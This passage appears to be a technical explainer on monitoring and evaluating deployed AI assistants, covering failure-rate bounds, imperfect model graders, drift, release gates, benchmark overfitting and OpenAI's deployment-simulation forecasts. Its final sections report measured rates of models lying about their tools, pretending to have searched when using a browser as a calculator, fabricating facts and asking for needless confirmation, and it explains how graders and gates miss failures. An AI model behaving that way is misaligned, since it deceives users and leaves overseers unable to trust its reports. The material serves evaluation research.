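(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

With 50,000 conversations a month, a rate of 1% would mean 500 improper credits a month. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the clerks would have to read 3,000 conversations without finding an improper credit.

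The rule assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred replies from 30 long conversations provide less information than 300 replies from different customers, since one misunderstanding can cause errors throughout a conversation. The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer catches only 60% of failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*.

### Rare failures and an imperfect grader

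Reading 3,000 conversations takes a long time, so teams often use a model grader. Suppose 0.1% of conversations contain a failure, and the grader catches 90% of failures and clears 99.5% of good conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it gives these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good conversations | about 500 | about 99,400 | 99,900 |
| Total | about 590 | about 99,410 | 100,000 |

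The grader flags 0.59% of traffic, nearly six times the true failure rate, and only about 15% of what it flags is a real failure. It wrongly flags only a small share of good conversations, but there are so many of them that the false alarms outnumber the real failures.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for use with screening tests:

π = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Here π is the prevalence, *f* is the share of conversations flagged, *s* is the share of failures the grader catches (its sensitivity) and *c* is the share of good conversations it clears (its specificity). In the example, the numerator is 0.005895 + 0.995 − 1 = 0.000895 and the denominator is 0.895, which gives the correct 0.1%.

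When failures are rare, a small error in estimating the grader's accuracy can badly distort the corrected prevalence. If the team estimated that the grader cleared 99.6% of good conversations, when the true figure was 99.5%, it would calculate a prevalence of 0.21%, twice the true value. An estimate of 99.4% would give a prevalence slightly below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty about the grader's error rates, and a method for deciding how many good and bad cases people should label. In this example, nearly all the uncertainty comes from *c*. To estimate the prevalence to within about 0.04 percentage points, clerks would have to label roughly 155,000 good conversations.

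The clerks can do much less work by reading only the 590 flagged conversations. They find about 90 real failures, and dividing by the 90% catch rate gives 100. This method doesn't use *c*, but it still depends on *s*. If the grader catches only 45% of failures, there are 200 of them. Checking a sample of cleared conversations is unlikely to show which catch rate is right. In the original example, only 10 of the 99,410 cleared conversations contain a failure, so a random sample of 3,000 would probably include none. The team could add known failures to the traffic and count how many the grader flags, though real failures may be harder to spot.

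The team also needs to recheck the error rates whenever the assistant changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak. If *s* + *c* falls to 1, the grader flags good and bad conversations equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

### A coffee-ordering agent

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic check that was useless in this way. It was used on a deployed agent that takes orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, so the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. Human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The correction formula can't fix the estimate, because it gives zero divided by zero when a check catches no failures and clears every good conversation.

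The model grader had often detected problems. It scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. It added such notes to 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the grader marked 113 of those conversations down for brand voice because it had no more suitable category. It also used the brand voice category for conversations in which a customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart and then asks to confirm the order anyway.

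None of this affected the pass/fail check, because the developers had never connected the check to the grader's scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, 121 failed, all because the agent had not replied.

The developers could connect the two, but people would have to review 57% of conversations if every note were sent to them. Zhang and colleagues work for the company behind the agent. A script generated the customers' messages, so the study doesn't show how often real customers meet these defects. Still, the results are a good reason to test a monitoring system with known failures before assuming that no alerts means no problems.

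### Measuring drift

*Drift* is change over time in users, inputs, the system or the correct answers that makes earlier measurements out of date. One way to detect it is to sort replies into categories and compare their shares at two times:

| Reply | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| States an amount | 70% | 55% |
| Asks for a detail | 17% | 20% |
| Passes the customer to a clerk | 8% | 20% |
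| Declines to answer | 5% | 5% |

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose monitoring models with measures such as the *total variation distance*:

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of category *i* in the two periods. The differences in the table are 15, 3, 12 and 0 points, so D is half of 30 points, or 0.15. This means 15% of January's replies would have to move to a different category to match February's shares. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two periods have no category in common.

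Some distance will appear by chance even if nothing has changed. If a system splits its replies evenly between two categories, the distance between two samples of 100 replies will average about 0.06. A team can estimate this noise by splitting one week's replies at random and measuring the distance between the halves. The distance also depends on how replies are categorized. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a model to classify a borrower's risk, some replies began with "High risk" and then corrected themselves to medium, so recording only the first answer would make those replies look wrong.

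A change in users can produce a large distance even if the system stays the same. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a Gemini model 50 times for the best music album ever. It chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time and *Abbey Road* 10% of the time. When they added that the user was American, it chose *Abbey Road* 64% of the time, a distance of 0.54. A service that gained many American users could see its replies shift without any change to the model. (The experiment used fixed prompts and did not follow live traffic over time.)

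To tell the causes apart, the supplier can keep a fixed set of January's questions and ask the assistant all of them again in February, several times each:

| Replies to the stored questions | Replies to live questions | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Changed | Customers are asking different things |
| Changed | Changed | The system has changed, perhaps after a supplier's update |
| Unchanged | Unchanged, but complaints rise | The correct answers have changed |

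When both customers and system have changed, the supplier can estimate how much each contributed to a rise in the share of questions passed to a clerk. Suppose 10% of January's questions concerned the rebate, and the assistant passed on 35% of those and 5% of the rest, or 8% overall. In February, 40% of questions concern the rebate. At January's rates, the assistant would pass on 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 5% = 17%. It actually passes on 20%, so the new mix of questions accounts for 9 points of the 12-point rise and the system for about 3, assuming rebate questions are no harder than they were in January.

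The case in the last row of the table is the most dangerous because the distance can be zero. If the government changes the rebate and the assistant keeps quoting the old amount, its replies look stable. Only someone who knows the new rules, or a customer with the wrong bill, will notice the error.

Performance can also vary between groups of users. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, tested a digital receptionist in the lobby of an international financial institution by asking it the same 27 questions in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The average score was 23.15 out of 24, but scores for 14 of the questions differed between languages, one by 9 points. Meng collected only one answer per question in each language, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Asking each question several times would show which ones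 persist. The 9-point difference is still worth investigating, and the average alone would have hidden it.

### NIST and the EU AI Act

Official bodies have begun to address monitoring, but as of late 2026 they require little of it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in March, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and divides monitoring into six categories. For the billing assistant, these would cover whether its answers are still right (functionality), whether the service stays up (operations), whether customers understand it (human factors), whether fraudsters can exploit it (security), whether it follows the law (compliance) and whether it leaves people better off (large-scale impacts).

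The report describes difficulties but sets no requirements. Workshop participants complained that they had no trusted standards to follow and that it was often unclear what to measure or how to respond to anomalies.

The EU AI Act imposes monitoring and reporting duties on providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only explains bills would probably fall outside this category. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out the current text. Under Article 72, providers must have a written monitoring plan and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies with the Act. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within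 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

It is less clear whether these duties have any practical effect yet. An EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law did not postpone the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* (2026), an entry in a policy tracker, therefore treats these articles as applying to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, so a provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to monitor against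 yet.

The amendment also dropped a plan for a binding template. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### What monitoring misses

The team never learns many outcomes, such as whether a customer who didn't call back had understood her bill or given up. Even when the team can learn the right answer, it may arrive months later or cost too much to collect for every case.

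Privacy limits what a team can check. Reviewers may read about debts or illness in conversations, and removing those details can make it impossible to judge the advice. Rao and colleagues also note that a company's privacy commitments to business customers can prevent it from sharing logs with outside investigators. Outsiders often have to rely on public signals instead. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tracks 50 AI agents using downloads, online comments and similar data. Across those agents, the correlation between benchmark scores and adoption was only 0.05. Adoption also depends on price and convenience, so it does not measure how well an agent works.

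People don't report most failures, and complaints alone can't show how many go unreported. Suppose the supplier receives 12 complaints about wrong bills in a month, and clerks reviewing a random sample find 40 customers with wrong bills, of whom 2 had complained. If that 5% rate holds for all affected customers, the 12 complaints imply about 240 wrong bills. But because the rate is based on only 2 complaints, the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000. News coverage can also increase complaints even if the number of failures stays the same.

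Monitoring covers only released versions. If the benchmark gate rejects every version below 95%, the supplier never learns whether one that scored 93% would have served customers better. The released versions also have similar benchmark scores, and this range restriction will make the benchmark look like a worse predictor of live performance than it is. The supplier could safely run some rejected versions in shadow, without sending their replies to customers, and have clerks grade those replies. The grades would show whether the gate was rejecting accurate versions, but not whether customers would have understood the replies.

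## Gates and feedback between stages

The electricity supplier's first gate required a score of 95% on the benchmark. That rule doesn't cover scores that are only just over the line, or say who may ignore the result. A complete gate has four parts, which the team fixes before it sees any scores:

- a *measure*, such as the share of 600 billing questions that a version answers correctly
- a *threshold*, such as 95%, and which side of it is good
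- an *uncertainty rule*, which sets how sure the team must be that the true value is on the good side
- an *override rule*, which names the people who may set the decision aside and makes them write down why

If the uncertainty rule uses 95% confidence intervals, the supplier's gates can return four decisions:

| Result | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the benchmark | 95.3% to 98.1% | Promote to the next stage |
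| 96% on the benchmark | 94.1% to 97.3% | Collect more data |
| 93% on the benchmark | 90.7% to 94.8% | Hold until the team has fixed it |
| In live use, 20% of 400 customers contact the company again (limit 15%) | 16.4% to 24.2% | Roll back to the earlier version |

A score of 96% passes the supplier's original rule but not the interval rule. The original rule is lenient, because a version whose true accuracy was exactly 95% would pass about half the time. Under the interval rule, it would pass about one time in 40. But the interval rule requires more questions. If the score stayed at 96%, the team would need about 1,800 for the whole interval to be above 95%. The team should choose the number in advance, because adding questions until the version passes gives it many chances to pass by luck.

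*A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes the gates for Dash, Dropbox's workplace search assistant. A change fails if a citation is missing or if it exceeds a numerical limit, such as five seconds for the 95th-percentile response time. Ratings of tone and formatting are too subjective to block a release, so they only go on a dashboard. Each proposed change is first tested on about 150 standard queries, which takes under ten minutes, and then on a larger and stricter set in staging. After release, graders continuously score a sample of live traffic, and a bad result can trigger a rollback.

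A gate should rerun every test suite, even after a small edit. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added generic rules to the prompts of a small Qwen model. The model then passed 22 of 30 data-extraction tests, up from 4, but only 9 of 30 tests that required answers from documents with citations, down from 26. A team that ran only the extraction tests would have shipped the change, though these suites were small and synthetic.

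### Four routes back from live use

A live failure can become a regression test. Suppose a customer with two meters gets an explanation that covers only one. A clerk confirms the mistake, removes the personal details and writes the correct answer. The team adds a few close variants, because a fix may work only for the original wording. It checks that the current version fails these questions, fixes the fault, and keeps the questions for testing every later version. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a tool that generates variants for people to label. In a lab study with 16 people, the tool led to larger test sets and more specific prompts than a simpler tool did.

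It's hard to tell whether an intermittent fault is gone. The assistant gave improper credits in about 14% of the conversations in which a customer asked three times. If a fix did nothing, there would still be a 64% chance that three such conversations all went well. The team would need 20 clean conversations to bring that chance down to 5%.

A team can also use live outcomes to recalibrate a grader. It takes a random sample of conversations and waits to learn how they turned out, for example whether the company later had to reverse a credit. Clerks then read the conversations that the grader passed but that ended badly, to see whether the grader missed something or there was another cause. The team rewrites the grading instructions using half of the sample and tests them on the other half. Dropbox uses people's judgement instead of outcomes. Every few weeks, its staff label a sample of answers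 and adjust the grader when its results differ from theirs. This keeps the grader in line with the staff, but it won't reveal problems that they also overlook, such as the soothing assistant's failure to mention cheaper tariffs.

When the mix of customer questions changes, the team can sort live questions by topic and weight each topic's benchmark score by its share of traffic. Suppose a version gets 70% of rebate questions right and 98% of everything else. With January's mix, in which 10% of questions concern the rebate, its weighted score is 95.2%. With February's 40%, the score is 86.8%, although the assistant hasn't changed. If only 60 of the 600 benchmark questions concern the rebate, those 60 now determine 40% of the score, and the score's standard error triples from about 0.8 to 2.4 points, so the team would need to write more rebate questions. It would also need a separate gate for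 rare but serious failures, because they have almost no effect on a score weighted by traffic.

Finally, a team may need to change a threshold when results differ between stages. The version that asks questions was 90% accurate with the supplier's simulated customers but 82% accurate with recruited ones. If the supplier wants at least 80% with real people, and the 8-point difference holds for other versions, it should require 88% with simulated customers. It should apply the new threshold from the next version onwards, so that it isn't tempted to set it just below a score it already has. If live accuracy is always 15 points below the benchmark score, no threshold can ensure 90% live accuracy, because it would have to be 105%. The team has to change the benchmark's questions instead.

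### Nubank's customer-support agents

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes gates and feedback at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. In the faster of the team's two loops, experts edit one part of an agent's prompt, model graders score it on real or simulated conversations, and the failures go back to the experts. A new version goes live only if it scores at least as well as the current one. It starts with 1 to 5% of traffic while the team monitors satisfaction, errors and transfers to human staff.

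In the slow loop, live results lead to larger changes to the agent, such as new procedures or redesigned tools. Gupta and colleagues don't describe live results changing the offline tests or the graders, although the test conversations come from real customers. Three analysts labelled these conversations, and the team tuned its graders to match the majority verdict. The tuned graders agreed with the analysts 73% to 89% of the time on held-out conversations, depending on the check.

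The bank compared new agents with earlier ones in live A/B tests. Its measure of satisfaction was a net promoter score, the share of enthusiastic customers minus the share of unhappy ones, from a question asked right after the conversation. Self-service is the share of requests resolved without human staff. All figures are in percentage points:

| Agent | Change in self-service | Change in satisfaction | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
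|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +2.9 | +40 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +4.8 | +38.3 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +29 | +37 | −10 |
| Product explanation | −1.5 | +12.3 | −6.2 |
| Credit limit | +7.5 | +4.5 | −7.1 |

These are large gains, measured on real customers, but they don't show how much the evaluation process contributed. The original card-delivery agent could only search help articles and transfer people to staff. Later versions could track a card and order a replacement, which would please customers regardless of how the bank tested the agent. The comparison with human experts is also uneven, because staff receive the cases that the agent couldn't handle.

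For the card-delivery agent, Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation between offline and live improvement. The versions whose failure rates fell most in offline tests, by 20 to 25 points, had the largest satisfaction gains, while a version with little offline improvement also improved little live. The relationship doesn't hold across agents. Offline failures fell by only 3.5 points for the debt agent, but its satisfaction score rose by 40. For the credit-limit agent, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, and satisfaction rose by 4.5. Each agent has its own graders, so a team would have to learn for each agent how much live improvement to expect from an offline improvement.

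Gates can be too strict. A card-delivery agent built on GPT-5 did better than one built on GPT-4.1 on every offline check except conciseness, and it also did better with customers. A gate that required every measure to stay level or improve would have blocked the GPT-5 agent because it was less concise.

### A release gate and a failure log

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed a marketing assistant through 38 test runs in four weeks, before its first external launch. The gate promotes a build only if it meets all five thresholds:

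| Measure | Promote | Roll back |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases that succeed | At least 80% | Below 56% |
| Research conversations that keep their context | At least 90% | Below 63% |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Below 66.5% |
| Answers needing evidence that cite a source | At least 80% | Below 56% |
| 95th-percentile response time | Under 15 seconds | Not clearly defined |

The rollback line is 70% of each threshold, and results between the two lead to a hold. That works for percentages but not for response times, where lower is better. Read literally, the published pseudocode would roll back any build that responded in under 10.5 seconds. The real gate can't have worked that way, because it promoted a build that responded in 8 seconds. To avoid this ambiguity, a gate's definition should state whether higher or lower values are better.

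The gate promoted 36 builds, held none and rolled back two. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the relevant answers cited a source. Maiorano then removed measures from the gate and found that without the citation measure, both builds would have passed. This result is circular, because missing citations were the only reason the builds counted as bad.

The gate has no rule for handling uncertainty. It promoted two builds on 13 tests each, in reduced diagnostic runs. Even a build that passes all 13 tests could have a true success rate of 79%, which is below the threshold.

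Human raters often disagreed with the automatic checks. Two people judged 60 responses without seeing the checks' verdicts and agreed with them on 67% and 63% of the responses (kappas of 0.17 and 0). Some disagreement is reasonable, since 16 of the 20 automatic failures were for slowness, which readers can't see in a transcript. But a model grader also rejected 9 of the 40 responses that had passed, some for inventing product features.

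PSA-Eval, Meng's framework for the trilingual receptionist, is built around failures instead of scores. Each failure record holds the question, language, prompt version, score, review and retest status. An answer becomes a candidate failure if it scores below 20 out of 24, if the model grader rates its risk as anything but "excellent", if scores for the same question differ by 3 points or more between languages, or if a human reviewer rejects it. The team then makes the smallest repair it can and retests the question along with similar ones and its versions in the other languages. It closes the case after at least three clean batches in a row, which Meng calls a compromise between cost and confidence.

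The pilot shows why several triggers are useful. Four of the 81 answers scored below 20, yet the grader had rated three of them "excellent" for risk. It had also given all 81 answers full marks for consistency between languages, because it received only one answer at a time. The pilot only identified candidates, so the repair procedure and the closing rule remain untested.

| | What it measured | What it did not measure |
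|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Satisfaction and self-service with real customers; graders' agreement with analysts | How much the evaluation process contributed; how rejected versions would have done |
| Maiorano | Gate decisions in 38 runs; agreement with people on 60 responses | Anything in live use |
| Meng | Scores for 81 answers; differences between languages | Whether repairs last; graders' agreement with people; any fall in live failures |

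### Overfitting a test set

Feedback can also spoil a test. Each time the billing team changes its assistant in response to a benchmark score, the assistant fits those 600 questions a little better, including their accidental features. Hardt (2015) warns in *The reusable holdout* that a company's internal benchmark can become unreliable in this way.

The danger depends on whether the team chose its versions before seeing any scores. Suppose it tests *k* versions on *n* questions. If it fixed all the versions in advance, the largest error among their scores grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). If each version depends on earlier scores, the error can grow as fast as √(*k* / *n*). For 1,000 questions and 100 versions, up to constant factors:

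- versions fixed in advance: √(ln 100 / 1,000) ≈ 0.07
- each version dependent on earlier scores: √(100 / 1,000) ≈ 0.32

An attack described by Blum and Hardt (2015) in *The Ladder* shows where the faster growth comes from. Someone submits many sheets of random answers to 1,000 yes/no questions. About half of the sheets score above 50% by luck. The attacker keeps those and, for a final submission, takes their majority answer to each question. Each sheet has only a tiny advantage, but voting combines the advantages. These are the expected scores:

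| Random sheets | Best single sheet | Majority vote of the lucky half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |

On new questions, all of these would score about 50%. With 100 sheets, the attack inflates the score by 7 points, much less than the formula's 32, because the formula leaves out a constant. But the inflation keeps growing with the number of sheets, while the best single sheet's score hardly rises.

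Developers who aren't trying to cheat overfit much less. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* also reports little overfitting across more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who use the score only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best don't learn enough from it to overfit badly.

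This is only partly reassuring for the billing team. Kaggle contestants see just a score, but the team reads each question its assistant got wrong and rewrites the prompt to correct the answer. The team may also keep doing this for a long time. One practitioner told Lee and Kahng about spending two months doing nothing but adjusting prompts.

Adding scenarios to a test set doesn't prove that a team has avoided overfitting. Maiorano's test set grew from 59 to 133 scenarios while the success rate fell slightly, which Maiorano takes as evidence against overfitting. But harder new scenarios could lower the average even if the assistant had overfitted the old ones. Progress can also stall after a few rounds when researchers keep rebuilding a benchmark from a model's failures, according to a proof mentioned in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

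### Fresh questions, limited disclosure and the Ladder

The simplest remedy is a fresh *holdout*, a set of questions that the team has never used. If the assistant scores 96% on the familiar questions and 91% on 600 new ones from the same mailbox and period, overfitting probably explains most of the difference. The new questions are no longer fresh once developers have studied them, and the next set will take another two weeks of clerks' time.

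A holdout lasts longer when someone outside the development team keeps the questions and reveals as little as possible about the results. In the reusable holdout that Hardt describes, developers work freely with open data but can check their conclusions only through a program that limits how much any one hidden item affects its answers. The number of safe checks grows roughly with the square of the number of hidden items, so doubling the holdout allows about four times as many. *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017) adds that the size of holdout needed depends much more on how often checks contradict what the developers believed than on how often they confirm it.

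Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler still:

1. Score the new version on the hidden questions.
2. Compare the result with the best score reported so far.
3. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, report it, rounded, as the new best.
4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

The margin can be the standard error of the difference between the two versions on the same questions. Suppose a new billing assistant gets 10 questions right that the best version got wrong, and gets 4 wrong that the best version got right. On 600 questions, that is a gain of 1 point, and the margin is about 0.6, so the developers see the new score. With 8 gained and 6 lost, the improvement is 0.3 points, which is below the margin, so they see the old score again and can't chase small accidental gains.

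The Ladder's worst-case error grows roughly as (log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3) for *k* versions tested on *n* questions. With 1,000 questions and 100 versions, this is 0.23 up to a constant, not much better than 0.32. With 10,000 versions it rises only to 0.25, so the method is most useful when a team tests many versions.

Used as a gate, the Ladder also hides regressions, because a worse version gets the previous best score. The billing team could use the Ladder for a closed benchmark that measures progress, keep an open set for finding faults, and have whoever runs the closed benchmark report any serious drop. When new rebate questions arrive from live use, half could go into each set.

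### Failures that nobody sees

Fresh questions don't help much if they come from an unrepresentative set of failures. Suppose 200 customers get wrong bills, 100 who use the website and 100 who phone. Website customers report 10% of errors and phone customers report 1%, so the supplier hears of ten website errors and one phone error. It turns all eleven into regression tests, starts with the website and fixes every error there. Complaints fall by about 90%, but wrong bills fall by only half.

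If the supplier knew the reporting rates, it could recover the true numbers by weighting each website report by 10 and each phone report by 100. But the estimate for phone customers would depend on one report. It would be better to draw some of the new tests from a random sample of all conversations, including those nobody complained about.

A gate creates a similar blind spot because customers only use the versions that pass it. Nubank's team used its graders' scores to drop unpromising card-delivery agents before they went live. This protects customers, but the reported correlation leaves out any version that the graders disliked and customers would have liked. The gate also narrows the range of scores among live versions. This range restriction can lead to the opposite mistake, where a team removes a useful gate because the benchmark no longer seems to predict live results.

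Shadow runs can't show how customers would have reacted to a rejected version. To learn that, a team could occasionally choose a version at random from those that narrowly failed and release it to 1% of customers. The supplier might reasonably do this with a version that scored 94% on the benchmark, but not with one that gave improper credits.

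## Deployment simulation: forecasting a new model's behaviour from real conversations

A team can also test an unreleased model on conversations that real users have already had. In *deployment simulation*, the team cuts off an old conversation just after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. The team collects many such replies and uses the share that contain a given failure to forecast how often that failure will occur in live use. It can check the forecast after release.

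The method resembles a shadow run, but it uses stored conversations, so the electricity supplier could test a new version without connecting it to the live service. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, published in June 2026 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, divides the method into five steps:

1. *Sample conversation openings.* The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps everything up to each message and deletes the rest.
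2. *Regenerate the next reply.* The candidate, meaning the model that may be released, answers each message.
3. *Audit for new failures.* An automated search looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list.
4. *Freeze the graders and forecasts.* The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grading instructions for each, and records how often each grader flags a simulated reply.
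5. *Measure again after release.* The team runs the same graders on live conversations. It checks whether it missed an important kind of failure, whether it predicted each rise or fall, and how close its rates were.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it means the team is forecasting what the graders will flag. If a grader misses half of all invented facts both times, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate is twice as high.

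### The test on four releases

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They covered four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as claiming to be working in the background. All are rare, and GPT-5.4's live rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

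They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The *previous-rate baseline* assumes each failure will be as common in the new model as in the last one. The second method uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover only nine of the harmful-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons across three model changes.

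To predict whether a failure would become more or less common, the researchers compared the simulated rates of the old and new models. This cancels any error that affects both equally. The results, grouped by how much the live rate changed, were:

| Change in the live rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
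| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

In the violent wrongdoing category, GPT-5.1 failed more often than GPT-5 on difficult prompts (4.1% against 1.8%) but less often in live use (19.7 per 100,000 replies against 35.2). The simulation correctly predicted that the live rate would fall. Difficult prompts can mislead because they are chosen from cases where an earlier model failed, and so can be a poor sample of what people usually ask.

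The 92% and 54% come from only 13 cases, though, and three of the difficult prompts' six misses have the same cause. None of the models produced extremist content in response to those prompts, so the forecast was no change, which the researchers counted as wrong each time. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. For GPT-5.4, the only release whose forecasts the researchers fixed before seeing live results, each method got 7 of 9 directions right. The simulation got all four large changes right, and the difficult prompts got two.

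### Forecast rates and last release's rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases). If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. Forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is the same distance.

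The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others in every model. A forecaster who knew only that invented facts are common and extremist content is rare would also get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The previous-rate baseline also held up in the main statistical test. The researchers scored each GPT-5.4 forecast by how probable it made the number of failures they later counted. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the p-value of 0.66 gives no support to the claim that it beats the baseline overall. Some categories show why (rates are per 100,000 replies):

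| Failure | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, which the baseline could not predict. Its large loss on fabricated facts cancelled that gain in the overall score. Most of the remaining deficit came from *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behaviour would fall, but it tripled, leaving the forecast 21 times too low.

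OpenAI puts more weight on the categories whose live rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, because these matter most to a release decision. The simulation was closer than the baseline in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, this selection favours the simulation, because the baseline repeats the old rate and so is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every selected category. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

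Before release, a team can see only where the forecast differs from the previous model's live rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by at least 1.5-fold in eight categories, and the live rate then moved in the predicted direction in five. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast was for a fall but the rate rose. Comparing the two models' simulated rates would have avoided the mistaken prediction for harassment, since those rates were nearly equal (37.6 and 36.5). OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make it hard to tell whether a predicted jump is real.

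### Forecasts fixed after release

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until 21 April, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to the outcomes. But OpenAI did not have this improved simulation when it decided to release GPT-5.4.

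Once they had seen the results, the researchers found two mistakes. A programming error had weakened the forecasts based on difficult prompts. A copying error had given GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which weakened the previous-rate baseline. Correcting them made the simulation look worse in both comparisons:

| Forecasts | Better than last release's rates | Better than difficult prompts |
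|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the update | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The simulation never clearly outperformed forecasts based on the previous release's rates. Its final advantage over forecasts based on difficult prompts had a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

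### Environment and conversation errors

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real service or because people start having different conversations. To separate these causes after GPT-5.4's release, the researchers reran the simulation on conversations from the model's own deployment. Because the model and conversations now matched live use, any difference from the live rate had to come from the environment. They then compared this run with the original simulation, which differed only in that GPT-5.4 had continued GPT-5.2's conversations.

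The two errors multiply:

live rate / forecast = (live rate / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / simulated rate on old conversations)

They can also partly cancel, if one makes the forecast too high and the other makes it too low.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The total error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live service. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later releases can show whether the large errors are gone.

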